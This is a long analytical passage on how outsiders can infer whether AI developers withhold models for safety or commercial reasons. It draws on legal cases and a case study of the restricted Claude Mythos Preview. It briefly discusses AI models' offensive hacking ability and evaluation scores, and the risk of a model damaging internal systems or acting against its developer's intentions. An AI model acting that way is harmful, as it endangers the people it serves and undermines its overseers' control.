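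But he was describing the cost with hindsight, and the decision depended on the *G* that the company expected at the time. In mid-2022 nobody had seen ChatGPT's success, and even OpenAI had planned a low-key launch. If Anthropic expected to earn $20 million from an early release, and put the harm from a race at $500 million, withholding Claude would imply only that *w* was above 0.04. If it expected to earn $200 million, *w* would have to be above 0.4. These sums are invented, but they show how much the conclusion depends on a forecast that Anthropic has not published.

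Claude's eventual launch is also not evidence for or against Anthropic's explanation of the delay. Once ChatGPT was out, the race had begun and holding Claude back could prevent much less of it, so *H* fell. ChatGPT had also shown that people wanted chatbots, so *G* probably rose. A safety-minded company and a commercial one would both have released Claude at that point.

### Unknown gains and harms

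Outsiders rarely know *G* or *H*, and their estimates can be far off. Suppose they know that *G* is $200 million but can only place *H* between $50 million and $5 billion. Withholding would then imply a *w* above 4 if *H* is $50 million, but only above 0.04 if *H* is $5 billion. Few companies would give up four dollars to prevent one dollar of harm to strangers, so anyone who calculates a *w* that high should suspect the estimates before crediting the company with unusual concern for others.

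*G* also differs between developers, even for similar models. Axios' *How ChatGPT rewired the tech world* (2023) reported that Google's internal work on generative AI had matched or exceeded OpenAI's before ChatGPT came out, but that Google had been more cautious about releasing it because of possible harms. It also reported fears inside Google that AI summaries in its search results could undermine its advertising profits. OpenAI had no such business to protect. If a public chatbot would have drawn people away from Google's search pages, *G* may have been negative for Google when it was positive for OpenAI. Once ChatGPT was drawing them away regardless, Google had much less to lose by releasing its own chatbot. Google's behaviour fits both explanations, though Axios did not report that advertising caused the earlier caution, and the concern about harm may have been decisive.

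Delaying the most capable models is usually expensive. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that developers have to recover their costs in the few months before competitors catch up, and that every week of delay shortens that period. On this view, *G* is normally well above zero for a leading model, and a developer that chooses to delay one gives outsiders better evidence of its motive than OpenAI did with Voice Engine. The argument is weaker for a limited release, where chosen customers still pay, and for a developer without enough chips to serve everyone.

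### When caution pays

An estimate of *G* based only on sales leaves out what a developer gains by holding back. Suppose a company would earn $200 million by releasing a model, but a dramatic announcement that the model is too dangerous to release would bring in $150 million in new investment and business. Releasing the model would mean giving up that $150 million, so the true *G* is $50 million. Withholding then implies only that *w* is above 0.1, whereas counting only sales would imply that it is above 0.4. If the publicity were worth more than $200 million, even a company with no concern for others would withhold the model.

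Spence anticipated this problem in a footnote, where he observed that education may bring returns besides higher wages, such as status, and that these belong in the calculation. His account of how employers learn also suggests that investors and journalists should become less impressed if many companies declare their models too dangerous and nothing dangerous follows. Such announcements then benefit companies less, *G* rises again, and withholding regains some of its value as evidence. How quickly this happens depends on whether anyone can find out if the danger was real, which is difficult while the model stays private.

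A reputation for safety can bring in money for much longer than a single announcement can. Banks, hospitals and governments may prefer a supplier they consider careful, and skilled researchers may prefer to work for one. A company could therefore lose money on one withheld model and earn it back on the next five. An outsider who examined that decision alone would see a real sacrifice and overestimate *w*.

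Some critics instead infer motive from what companies continue to do. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport objects to what he calls "doom trolling", in which AI companies warn of disaster while building the technology they warn about. He argues that if they believed the warnings, the only moral response would be to stop. In terms of the model, he takes continued development as proof that *w* is low. That follows only if stopping would prevent much of the harm. A company that expects its rivals to continue may think its own withdrawal would change little, and Anthropic also argues that safety research needs access to the most capable models. Both arguments are reasonable, but both also allow the company to stay in business.

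### Sincere but convenient beliefs

Even the developer may not know its own motive. People who estimate a danger may be influenced by how the answer would affect them, without noticing or lying. Tarn, the invented company whose new model finds flaws in software, would lose money by releasing it. At the meeting, a tester who puts the likely harm to hospitals at $500 million gets a friendly hearing, while a colleague who thinks $20 million is more realistic has to answer an hour of hard questions. If the finance team had forecast a large profit from the release, the colleague might have had the friendlier hearing.

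The executives are being honest when they say the model is too dangerous. But the danger may not be what drove their decision, because their estimate of it depended on the money. The simple model leaves this out because it treats *G* and *H* as separate quantities. The bias can also work in the other direction. A company that expects to earn a great deal from a launch is more tempted to underrate a danger than Tarn is to overrate one.

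Anthropic has discussed a similar question in its own field. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains models by rewarding answers that people prefer, which makes the models both more helpful and easier to sell. *Core views on AI safety* notes that researchers often debate whether developing this method "really" was safety research, and concludes that it was, because later safety techniques built on it. The reasoning is plausible, but the conclusion is also the one that best suits a company selling models trained this way. On a different question, whether AI will transform society quickly, the same document concedes that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development".

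Convenient beliefs are harder to detect than pretexts. If Tarn's executives had invented the danger to hospitals, an email or a former employee might expose them. If they had talked themselves into believing in it, their emails would match their announcement, and former employees would truthfully say that the executives were worried.

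## Which facts help outsiders tell the motives apart?

A fact about a withheld model, like the decision to withhold it, is evidence of motive only if safety-minded and commercial developers would produce it at different rates. Several such facts can add up to strong evidence if they do not share a cause, so a set of reassuring facts from the same press office should count as roughly one.

Seven questions tend to turn up facts of this kind.

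### 1. Did a rule published beforehand require the restriction?

Suppose that two years ago Tarn, the invented company whose model finds flaws in software, published a safety framework promising not to sell any model that could break into a test copy of a hospital network without human help. The new model can do this, and Tarn withholds it. Its finance staff could not have designed the rule to suit this model, because nobody knew then what the model would cost to run. If a company withheld models only when they lost money, its decisions would match an old safety threshold only by luck.

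The rule has to be specific enough that two readers would agree on whether it applies. The developer's record of following it matters even more. If Tarn released a profitable model last year that had also broken into the test network, Tarn did not follow the rule then, and something else probably explains its decision to withhold a model now.

Many published rules would allow a company to either release or withhold a model. OpenAI's leaders, for example, judge whether they have "sufficiently minimized" a risk. Developers also run most of the tests, and a company that wants a model to cross a threshold can test it more intensively. Since a company can rewrite its framework at any time, outsiders should look for the version in force before the model was finished. A missing rule proves little about motive, because a developer may encounter a danger nobody foresaw.

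### 2. What did staff write before the public explanation?

People who write price lists, launch calendars and board slides usually don't know how the company will later explain its decision, so they have little reason to tailor these documents to that explanation. If the records show that Tarn's security staff objected to the launch in March and executives cancelled it in April, they support the company's announcement. If they show that executives cancelled it in March because of the losses and asked the press office in April for a better reason, the danger to hospitals was a pretext. The draft Voice Engine announcement of 7 March 2024 is a similar record, but it shows only that OpenAI had planned a larger launch, not why the company changed course.

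It matters who wrote a record and for whom. Finance staff routinely calculate losses, so a memo about the cost of running a model would exist even at a company whose leaders cared only about safety. Minutes of the meeting where executives made the decision are much better evidence than papers from the finance or safety teams. Leaked documents are a biased sample, because people who leak tend to pick the ones that support their side of an internal dispute. Executives who expect a lawsuit may write little down, or copy in a lawyer so that they can later claim the message was confidential legal advice. Outsiders can't conclude much from missing records, since they don't know how many they haven't seen.

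### 3. Does the restriction match the claimed danger?

If Tarn fears that criminals will use its model to break into hospital networks, it should turn away customers who cannot prove their identity and block the model from attacking networks. It has no safety reason to turn away hospitals or to stop selling translation. A company with a commercial motive is more likely to shut out rivals, or small customers who cost more to serve than they pay.

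A restriction is too broad if, for example, Tarn turns away a respected university security laboratory, and too narrow if Tarn sells access to any company that spends $10 million a year without asking what it wants the model for. Excessive caution could explain the first mistake but not the second, so letting risky customers in is stronger evidence against a safety motive than keeping safe ones out. OpenAI's voice rules, which are stricter for real people's voices than for invented ones, fit a safety motive fairly well.

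Large, established customers are often both the easiest to trust and the most profitable. If Tarn admits 40 banks and hospital chains, either its security staff or its sales staff might have chosen them. Anthropic's choice of partners for Claude Mythos Preview is ambiguous in the same way. A developer may also have to withhold much more than a model's dangerous abilities, because a model that finds security flaws does so largely by being good at programming.

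### 4. Would cheaper safeguards have met the danger?

In the earlier example, release would earn $200 million and cause $500 million of harm, so a developer would withhold only if *w*, the profit it would give up to prevent one dollar of harm, was above 0.4. Suppose a filter costing $20 million would prevent 90% of the harm. Releasing the model with the filter would earn $180 million and leave $50 million of harm, so the developer would withhold only if *w* was above 180/50, or 3.6. Few companies care that much about strangers, so an outsider who saw this developer withhold the model should look for another reason.

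That conclusion depends on the filter stopping 90% of the harm. If it stops only 40%, $300 million of harm remains and *w* only needs to be above 0.6, as a conscientious developer's might well be. Skilled users do get past filters, and only the developer's own tests are likely to show which figure is closer to the truth.

Safeguards also take time to build. If Tarn needs eight months to finish the filter, an eight-month delay fits a safety motive, but an indefinite refusal needs further explanation. Some safeguards, such as continuous monitoring, hardly bother customers but are expensive for the developer. A developer that withholds a dangerous model because it does not want to pay for monitoring has mixed motives, even if everything it has said about the danger is true.

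### 5. How did rivals with equally capable models act?

Companies with similar models face roughly the same danger but have different finances. If four developers all withhold such models, and some have spare chips while others have too few, the shared danger is a better explanation than four separate business reasons. If only the company that is short of chips withholds its model, the shortage probably mattered.

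A careless rival is a poor standard of comparison. Several companies sold voice cloning in 2024 with little more than a box to tick as a safeguard, which shows that their standards were low, not that the danger was small. A release by one company may also lead even a safety-minded rival to follow. Companies may all hold back because caution earns good publicity, or because the same government has asked them to wait. Two models with equal scores on general tests may also differ greatly at the one dangerous task.

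Outsiders should compare what rivals do, not just what they publish. Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the U.S. Supreme Court to hear a case about its App Store, reprints a court order that shows why. Apple had argued that its commission was similar to its competitors', which was true of the advertised rates. The trial judge looked at what developers actually paid and found that Amazon advertised 30% but effectively charged 18%.

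### 6. What changed just before release?

When a developer ends a restriction, the timing gives outsiders more evidence about its motive. If Tarn withheld its model because of the danger, outsiders would expect Tarn to release it after its filters pass their tests or after hospitals have repaired their software. If Tarn withheld it because of the cost, they would expect a release after Tarn leases more chips, finds a cheaper way to run the model or raises the price. Outsiders can work out the order of many of these events from system cards, price lists and news of chip deals. If a developer releases a model with the same safeguards it had when the developer called it too dangerous, the developer needs to explain what changed, unless outside defenses have improved.

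A release that follows a rival's launch, as Claude's followed ChatGPT's, is poor evidence of motive. Several things may also change at once, as when a developer replaces a withheld model with a smaller one that is both cheaper to run and better protected. Developers usually announce new safeguards and seldom admit they were short of chips, so a timeline built from public statements will make safety look more important than it was. For instance, OpenAI introduced consent recordings with Custom Voices, but the market for voice products had also grown by then.

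### 7. Did the developer bear a visible cost?

Giving up a profitable release is evidence of concern for others, because a developer without that concern would not have done it. Outsiders can look for signs of the lost profit in cancelled contracts, customers lost to competitors and revenue forecasts from before the decision. They should then subtract whatever the developer gained from the restriction, such as publicity, higher prices from chosen customers or chips freed for research.

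A company can give up large sales of a product and still gain financially. In September 2012, the British company Reckitt Benckiser announced that it would stop selling Suboxone tablets, a treatment for opioid addiction, in the United States, saying that they put children at risk. By 2009 the tablets had been bringing in more than $700 million a year, according to a complaint that the Federal Trade Commission later filed against the company (FTC, 2019). Someone who knew only that figure might have thought the company was sacrificing profit to protect children.

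### The safety reason for withdrawing Suboxone

Reckitt's tablets no longer had patent or other legal protection from competition, so cheaper generic copies were coming. The FTC alleged that the company had developed a patented film that dissolves in the mouth and had worked to move patients onto it. By September 2012 the film had 70% of the Suboxone market, according to *Novel Tactics Impede Generic Competition to Suboxone Tablets*, an article from the American consumer group Public Citizen. The company therefore had far less to lose by withdrawing the tablets than their earlier sales suggested.

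Reckitt Benckiser said that on 15 September it had received an analysis of data from poison control centres, which found that children's rates of accidental exposure were significantly higher with the tablets. Three days later it told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, that it was discontinuing them. On 25 September it asked the FDA to require new safety measures from all makers of similar drugs, and to approve no generic versions until the agency had decided whether the company had discontinued the tablets for safety reasons.

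Reckitt had a lot of money at stake in the FDA's answer. To sell a generic drug in the United States, a company must show that it matches a drug the FDA has already listed. If the FDA finds that the original maker withdrew its drug for safety reasons, it removes the drug from the list, and generic makers can no longer refer to it in their applications. Accepting Reckitt's explanation would therefore have blocked much of its competition.

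The FDA replied on 22 February 2013. Its *Determination That SUBOXONE (Buprenorphine Hydrochloride and Naloxone Hydrochloride) Sublingual Tablets* (2013) recounts that it found the request premature because the tablets were still on sale, but reviewed the safety evidence anyway and concluded that safety did not require a withdrawal. Reckitt Benckiser (2013) told investors three days later that the FDA had denied its petition and approved generics. Reckitt stopped distributing the tablets in March, about six months after announcing that they endangered children. Patients needed time to change medicines, which could explain some of that delay. In June, after checking newer research, the FDA confirmed that the tablets had not been withdrawn for safety reasons.

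Reckitt's petition undermined its case in another way. According to Public Citizen, the company wanted generic makers to use child-resistant, single-dose packaging. If that packaging would have made a rival's tablets safe enough to sell, Reckitt could have tried it on its own tablets.

The FDA mainly assessed the danger, which doesn't settle the motive because a company can sincerely overestimate a danger. The evidence about motive came from elsewhere. The Justice Department announced an indictment alleging that executives at Indivior, the former Reckitt subsidiary that sold Suboxone, knew the main reason for the withdrawal was to delay approval of generic tablets. The FTC alleged that Reckitt had misrepresented the film as safer for children, and in July 2019 Reckitt agreed to pay $50 million to settle the case. Indivior agreed to pay a further $10 million, according to the FTC. Chopra (2019),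 then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the scheme involved lying to doctors and that he would have added a separate charge of deception.

These accusations fit the timing, the market share and the FDA's findings, so pretext is the most likely explanation. But the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Equitable Monetary Relief* (2019) records that the two sides settled without a trial or a ruling on any of the facts, so the judge in that case never decided why Reckitt withdrew the tablets.

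### The same-decision test

Reckitt might have both wanted to delay its competitors and worried about children. For decisions with one lawful and one unlawful reason, American courts use a method from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977).

In 1971, an Ohio school board decided not to rehire Doyle, an untenured teacher. The superintendent's letter gave two reasons. Doyle had called a radio station about a memorandum on how teachers should dress, and he had made obscene gestures at students in the cafeteria. The Constitution protected the call but not the gestures. The trial court ordered the board to rehire Doyle with back pay because the call had played a "substantial part" in the board's decision.

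On 11 January 1977, the Supreme Court unanimously set that judgment aside. The justices reasoned that the trial court's rule could leave a teacher better off for having made the call, because a board with ample other reasons to let him go would have to keep him. Under the Court's test, Doyle first had to show that the protected call was a "motivating factor" in the decision. If he did, the board had to show that it would more probably than not have made the same decision without the call. The justices could not tell what the lower courts would have concluded under this test, so they sent the case back.

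For a withheld model, the same-decision test has to be applied to both the safety reason and the commercial reason. Suppose releasing its model would lose Tarn $50 million and cause $500 million of harm. If the model were harmless, Tarn would still withhold it to avoid the loss, so the safety reason was not necessary. To find out whether the commercial reason was necessary, an outsider has to imagine that release would not lose money, and then decide how much it would earn instead. If it would earn nothing, a company with any concern for others would withhold the model. If it would earn $200 million, only a company with a *w* above 0.4 would.

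The result can therefore depend on which figure is used. The usual earnings of similar models are a reasonable choice, though outsiders may not know those either. The school board had an easier task, because a personnel file was still an ordinary one with the radio call left out.

A developer can also lawfully withhold a model to save money, whereas a school board cannot lawfully let a teacher go to punish him for protected speech. Passing the test cleared the school board of liability, but for a developer it shows only which reason the decision depended on.

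### Less restrictive alternatives

Judges in antitrust cases can often leave motive aside and ask whether a company could have reached a legitimate goal with less harm to competition. Under the usual American method, the challenger first shows that a restriction harms competition, and the company then shows that it has a benefit. The challenger can still win by proving that a less restrictive alternative would have achieved the same benefit.

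Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Apple in 2020 over its rules for iPhone apps. Apple allowed apps only through its own App Store and required developers to use its payment system for digital purchases, from which it usually kept 30%. The Congressional Research Service's *Appeals Court Holds That Apple's "Walled Garden" Does Not Violate Federal Antitrust* explains that Apple also reviewed apps for security, privacy and reliability before releasing them.

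Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Epic's federal antitrust claims in September 2021. According to a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, she found that Apple's reasons for the rules Epic challenged were not pretexts, and that Epic had not proved that an equally effective, less restrictive alternative existed. The Ninth Circuit upheld that result in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc.* in April 2023. One of the three judges, Sidney Thomas, partly disagreed. Fortune (2023) quoted him as writing that nobody could properly assess the less restrictive alternatives without first defining the right market, which he wanted the trial judge to do.

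The American Antitrust Institute, which favours stronger enforcement, criticised the appeal court's standard, which required Epic to offer an alternative "virtually as effective" as Apple's restriction. Epic lost even though its proposal was based on a system that Apple already used to distribute apps for its computers. The objection is reasonable, because Apple evidently found that system safe enough for computers, although it could argue that phones need stricter protection. The courts accepted Apple's security reason as genuine, but they did not find that a closed store was the only way to keep phones safe, only that Epic had failed to prove there was another.

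A critic who thinks Tarn should have released its model with a filter would find it very hard to meet the same standard, because showing that the filter worked almost as well as withholding the model would require test results that only Tarn has.

### What Apple's documents revealed

Four years later, the same judge rejected different security reasons from Apple. Her 2021 judgment had also found that Apple broke California law by stopping developers from telling customers about other ways to pay. She ordered Apple to stop prohibiting buttons and links to outside payment pages, and the order took effect in January 2024.

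Apple then allowed such links but charged a 27% commission on purchases made through them. Processing a payment cost developers more than the 3% they saved, so selling through an outside link cost them more than selling through Apple. Apple also limited where developers could put links and how they could look, and defended some of these limits as protection against fraud and breaches of privacy.

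After six days of testimony in May 2024, Gonzalez Rogers suspected that Apple's explanation was a "reverse-engineered, litigation-ready justification". She ordered Apple to hand over all its documents about the decision, and on 30 April 2025 she held the company in contempt.

The documents included slides from 2023 that compared two plans. Commission-free links with tight limits on their placement could have cost Apple anywhere from hundreds of millions of dollars to billions, while a 27% commission with looser limits would have cost it tens of millions. Apple adopted both the 27% commission and the tight limits. A vice-president had testified under oath that Apple chose the 27% rate on 16 January 2024, but the documents showed that it had chosen the rate in July 2023. A consultants' report that Apple offered as the basis for the rate was dated January 2024.

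Apple had told the judge that an outside link near its own purchase button would expose users to fraud. She found no business document from the time that mentioned this risk, and called the explanation a pretext. She could draw a conclusion from the lack of such documents because she had ordered Apple to produce everything relevant.

Other restrictions did not match the danger Apple claimed. Apple cited privacy when it banned payment links that could pass on information about the user, but it let developers use such links for any other purpose. It required a full-screen warning before outside purchases of digital goods but not of physical goods. One employee working on the warning's text suggested mentioning an "external website" because the phrase "sounds scary, so execs will love it".

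Judge Smith's decision for the Ninth Circuit in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* (11 December 2025) upheld the findings that Apple was in contempt and had acted in bad faith. The court overturned part of the penalty, including a complete ban on commissions for outside purchases. It relied mainly on how Apple's commission affected developers, because good intentions do not normally excuse disobeying a court order. Apple's motive still mattered, because its bad faith ruled out the defence that it had honestly misread the order.

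Apple argues that the original order did not mention commissions, and that a court should not punish a company for violating an order's "spirit". Constantin (2026), in *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*, reported in June that the justices had taken the case. They limited their review to one legal question (iClarified, *Supreme Court to Hear Apple's Appeal of App Store Contempt Ruling*, 2026). The appeal was still pending on 26 November (Levytam, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*, 2026). Apple did not dispute the contents of its documents in either of the two questions it put to the justices, so a win would not make its security explanation more credible.

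### What courts have that outsiders lack

Courts can compel people to hand over documents and testify under oath. In Apple's case, executives gave a misleading account at the first hearing, and the judge learned how the company had really made its decision only after she obtained the documents. Outsiders usually have to rely on a company's own account, which is not given under oath.

Getting the documents was slow even for a federal judge. By the end of September 2024, Apple had reviewed about 1.5 million documents and produced 89,000. It claimed more than a third of the relevant ones were confidential legal communications, then later withdrew about 42% of those claims. In the Suboxone case, the FTC demanded documents in June 2013. More than a year later, the FTC (2014) asked a court to enforce that demand in a dispute over papers Reckitt had withheld as privileged.

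Courts also have a burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is thin. The school board had to prove that it would have let Doyle go anyway, and Epic had to prove that a less restrictive alternative existed. If the burden in either case had been on the other side, the same evidence might have led to the opposite result. Outsiders arguing about a withheld model have not agreed on who bears the burden. A sceptic expects the developer to prove that it was sincere, and a supporter expects critics to prove that it was not, so they can agree on every fact and still reach opposite conclusions.

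Legal proceedings are also slow compared with AI development. The contempt ruling came 15 months after Apple's new rules took effect, and the FTC sued Reckitt six years after first demanding its documents. A developer that withholds a model for six months may have released or replaced it long before a court could establish why it was withheld. The FDA answered Reckitt's petition in only five months because it examined the danger and did not need to investigate the executives' motives.

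A court also needs a legal claim before it can order anyone to produce documents. Epic was enforcing an earlier court order, and the FTC had an antitrust claim. A company that withholds an AI model to save money but tells the public the model is dangerous may not have given anyone grounds to sue.

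## Why did Anthropic hold back Claude Mythos Preview?

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose AI model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but offered only to organisations it chose. The company's stated reason was that the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that criminals could do great damage with it. Outsiders have tested that danger more thoroughly than the one OpenAI cited for Voice Engine. But Anthropic also had a plausible business reason. Customers were buying its existing models so fast that it may not have had enough chips to run a larger one for everyone.

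### From internal use to public release

Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic first spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage the company's internal systems, a precaution it had not taken with any earlier model.

The public learned of the model by accident on 26 March, when *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) described a draft announcement that Anthropic had left in an unsecured data store. In the draft, Anthropic introduced a model larger than its Opus models, until then its most powerful, and warned that it was far ahead of any other in hacking ability. Anthropic also said the model was expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. A spokesperson told Fortune that a small group of customers was testing the model and that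 the company was "being deliberate about how we release it".

Anthropic made the formal announcement on 7 April, together with a programme to help defenders find and repair flaws before attackers could use them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 for every million tokens they sent to the model and $125 for every million it wrote. (A token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than a word.)

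Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself to the public. It hoped to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous answers, and intended to try those safeguards on a weaker Opus model first.

On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to the preview. A week later it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with new safeguards. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, two-fifths of the preview's price. Eight days before that launch, Anthropic (2026) had announced that it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares on the stock market.

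Fable 5 was on sale for three days before the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw it on 12 June. It returned on 1 July.

### A decision outside the safety framework

Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that the decision to hold back the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

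Under the policy, Anthropic assessed the risks that the model would act against its developer's intentions, greatly speed up AI research, or help people make chemical or biological weapons, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It covered hacking by customers in a separate part of the card, and the policy set no threshold at which the model's hacking ability would be a reason not to sell it.

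The LessWrong discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* contains two readings of the footnote. The pessimistic one is that the policy failed to stop a dangerous model, and the more generous one is that the policy was not meant to cover the specific danger the model posed. In both cases, Anthropic's leaders were free to release the model and chose not to. A company looking for a pretext would have done better to cite its policy than to disclaim it, so the footnote is slight evidence that the announcement was candid.

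Anthropic's record of following the policy is less reassuring. Another post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that the company missed its own deadline for publishing an account of the model's risks. Some partners had used Mythos for several weeks before the system card came out.

OpenAI's framework does cover hacking, but it would not have settled whether to withhold Mythos Preview either. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex even though it had rated the model High for cybersecurity, the first time it had given a model that rating.

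### How dangerous was the model?

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had worked out how to exploit many of them without human help. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of large AI companies, questioned whether the published evidence could support such claims. The objection is serious because outsiders can learn little from the number of flaws a tool finds without also knowing how many false alarms it raised, how much human checking was involved, and how many of the flaws older and cheaper tools would have found.

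Publishing details of unrepaired flaws would have helped attackers, so for many of them Anthropic published cryptographic hashes instead. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and anyone who later sees the document can recompute the code to confirm that the text has not changed. The hashes will let Anthropic prove that it knew about particular flaws in April, but not how serious those flaws were or how often the model was wrong.

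The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provided better evidence. It had built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that no model had finished. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit security flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic's publicity had led with the flaws Mythos found. A model that turns known flaws into working attacks is still dangerous in the hands of criminals, because many organisations are slow to repair those flaws. Epoch's review therefore supports Anthropic's reason for restricting the model better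 than it supports some of the advertising.

### The choice of partners

A head start is useful only to people who can repair widely used software, such as the companies that make operating systems, browsers and network equipment. Anthropic also included maintainers of free software, who are unlikely to become large customers, and gave $4 million to groups that look after it. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the June group added industries such as power, water and healthcare. The company estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

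The same list is also consistent with a commercial motive. Many of the first partners are among the world's largest buyers of software, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their own cloud customers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explained that only organisations on an "allow-list" could use the model through Amazon. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* called the programme Anthropic's "most concrete enterprise moat", meaning a barrier that keeps business customers from leaving for a rival.

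The restriction to cybersecurity work is better evidence of Anthropic's motive than the partners' names. Mythos Preview was also Anthropic's best model for ordinary programming, which is much of what business customers pay for. If Anthropic had only wanted to reserve its best product for its best customers, it would have let them use it for everything. The restriction is consistent with a fear of misuse, but also with a shortage of chips, since it limited how much the partners could use the model.

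### Was Anthropic short of chips?

The leaked draft is the earliest evidence for a shortage. Anthropic wrote it before it had to defend the decision, and mentioned both the cost of running the model and the danger of hacking. When it launched Project Glasswing twelve days later, Anthropic gave the danger as the reason for the restriction and did not mention cost as an obstacle. The system card attributes the decision "largely" to the model's hacking skills, so there may have been a smaller reason that Anthropic did not name.

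However, the draft is weaker evidence than it first appears. It was an early version of a public announcement, so it shows what the company was willing to tell its customers, not what its leaders said to each other. Companies often warn customers that a large model will be expensive. Most of what Nolan reported from the draft about the release concerned hackers, and the draft already included the plan to start the release with defenders.

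Other evidence came from outsiders or unnamed sources. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that limited computing capacity was also a reason for the restriction. OpenAI described Anthropic as short of computing capacity in a memo to its own investors, but the memo is weak evidence by itself because OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for those investors. White House officials, who had less to gain from the claim, were concerned about whether Anthropic had enough capacity to serve more users of Mythos. But their concern was about widening access in the spring, which does not show why Anthropic restricted it in the first place.

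Anthropic's finances make a computing shortage plausible. Amodei has said that the company planned its computing for tenfold growth in a year, and that revenue then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, revenue would grow more than 80-fold in a year. Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 reconstructed from the record* cites reported revenue of $4.8 billion in that quarter and a projection of $10.9 billion for the next. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that, according to SpaceX's share prospectus, Anthropic rents extra computing capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. If the agreement runs for three years, it began about a month before Fable 5 went on sale.

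Anthropic has denied that computing capacity drove the decision. Amodei has said that releasing Mythos would have helped Anthropic commercially, but that the company waited because of the danger. He has also said that Mythos used only a "tiny fraction" of the company's computing.

Amodei's remark is plausible. Even if the partners had used all $100 million of their free credits between April and June, that would have been about 1% of the revenue Anthropic expected in those months, and the share of its chips was probably similar. But Mythos used so little because Anthropic had admitted so few organisations. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic could have served everyone without knowing how much the public would have used. If 50 organisations use 1% of a company's chips and a public release multiplies use by 30, the model needs 30% of the chips, and the company has to take them from customers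 who are already paying for something else. The remark therefore shows that Anthropic had enough chips for Project Glasswing, but not that it had enough for a general release.

A shortage of chips also reduces what a company gives up by withholding a model. Suppose an hour of computing earns Anthropic $10 running an Opus model and $12 running Mythos. Selling an hour of Mythos adds $12 in revenue if some chips are idle, but only $2 if every chip is busy, because Anthropic must then stop selling an hour of Opus. Anthropic could therefore truthfully say that customers wanted Mythos and would have paid more for it, yet lose relatively little by refusing them.

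But a company that is short of chips can raise its price until demand falls to what it can serve, instead of refusing customers. Anthropic had already priced Mythos Preview at $25 and $125 per million tokens, which would have kept most casual users away, and it could also have limited how much each customer used. It did both with Fable 5, which it released while still short of capacity. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, subscribers would have the model at no extra cost until 22 June, then have to buy credits until "sufficient capacity" allowed the company to include it in subscriptions again. A shortage could explain a high price or usage limits for Mythos Preview in April, but not why Anthropic refused to sell it for anything except security work.

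Part of the capacity argument is still plausible. Fable 5 was priced 60% lower than Mythos Preview, so it may have been much cheaper to run. Anthropic described the newer models as comparable to the preview or somewhat stronger, but it has not published the cost of serving any of them. If the preview was so expensive to run that it would have lost money even at $125, a public launch in April would have made little commercial sense. In that case, the draft's remark that the model was not ready for general release might have been about cost as much as safety.

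### What OpenAI did with a similar model

On 30 April, little more than three weeks after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, the UK AI Security Institute published its results for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released generally, with safeguards. The institute tests models on 95 separate hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, as well as on the simulated attack on a company. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the scores on the hardest tasks.

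| Model | Expert tasks passed | Full attack simulations completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | |

The two leading models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, scored too closely to rank. Even if both had a one-in-four chance of finishing the simulation, their results over ten attempts would differ by at least one success about four times out of five. Both were about 20 points ahead of their makers' weaker models on the expert tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported the institute's view that hacking ability was emerging as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, any company with a strong enough programming model would soon have a strong hacking model too, even if it hadn't aimed for one.

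The comparison with OpenAI counts against Anthropic. OpenAI found a way to sell a model that was about as dangerous, which suggests that a less drastic remedy than withholding was available. Anthropic was also the one of the two companies reported to be short of chips.

But OpenAI may have been less cautious. A company under pressure to keep up may release a model with filters that are not good enough, and the institute's scores measured what the models could do, not how well the filters would hold against determined criminals. Anthropic also had less in place to start with. Its best public model in early April, Opus 4.6, had no system that blocked hacking requests, so Anthropic would have had to build and test a filter for Mythos almost from scratch. That work could plausibly have taken the nine weeks between the announcement and Fable 5.

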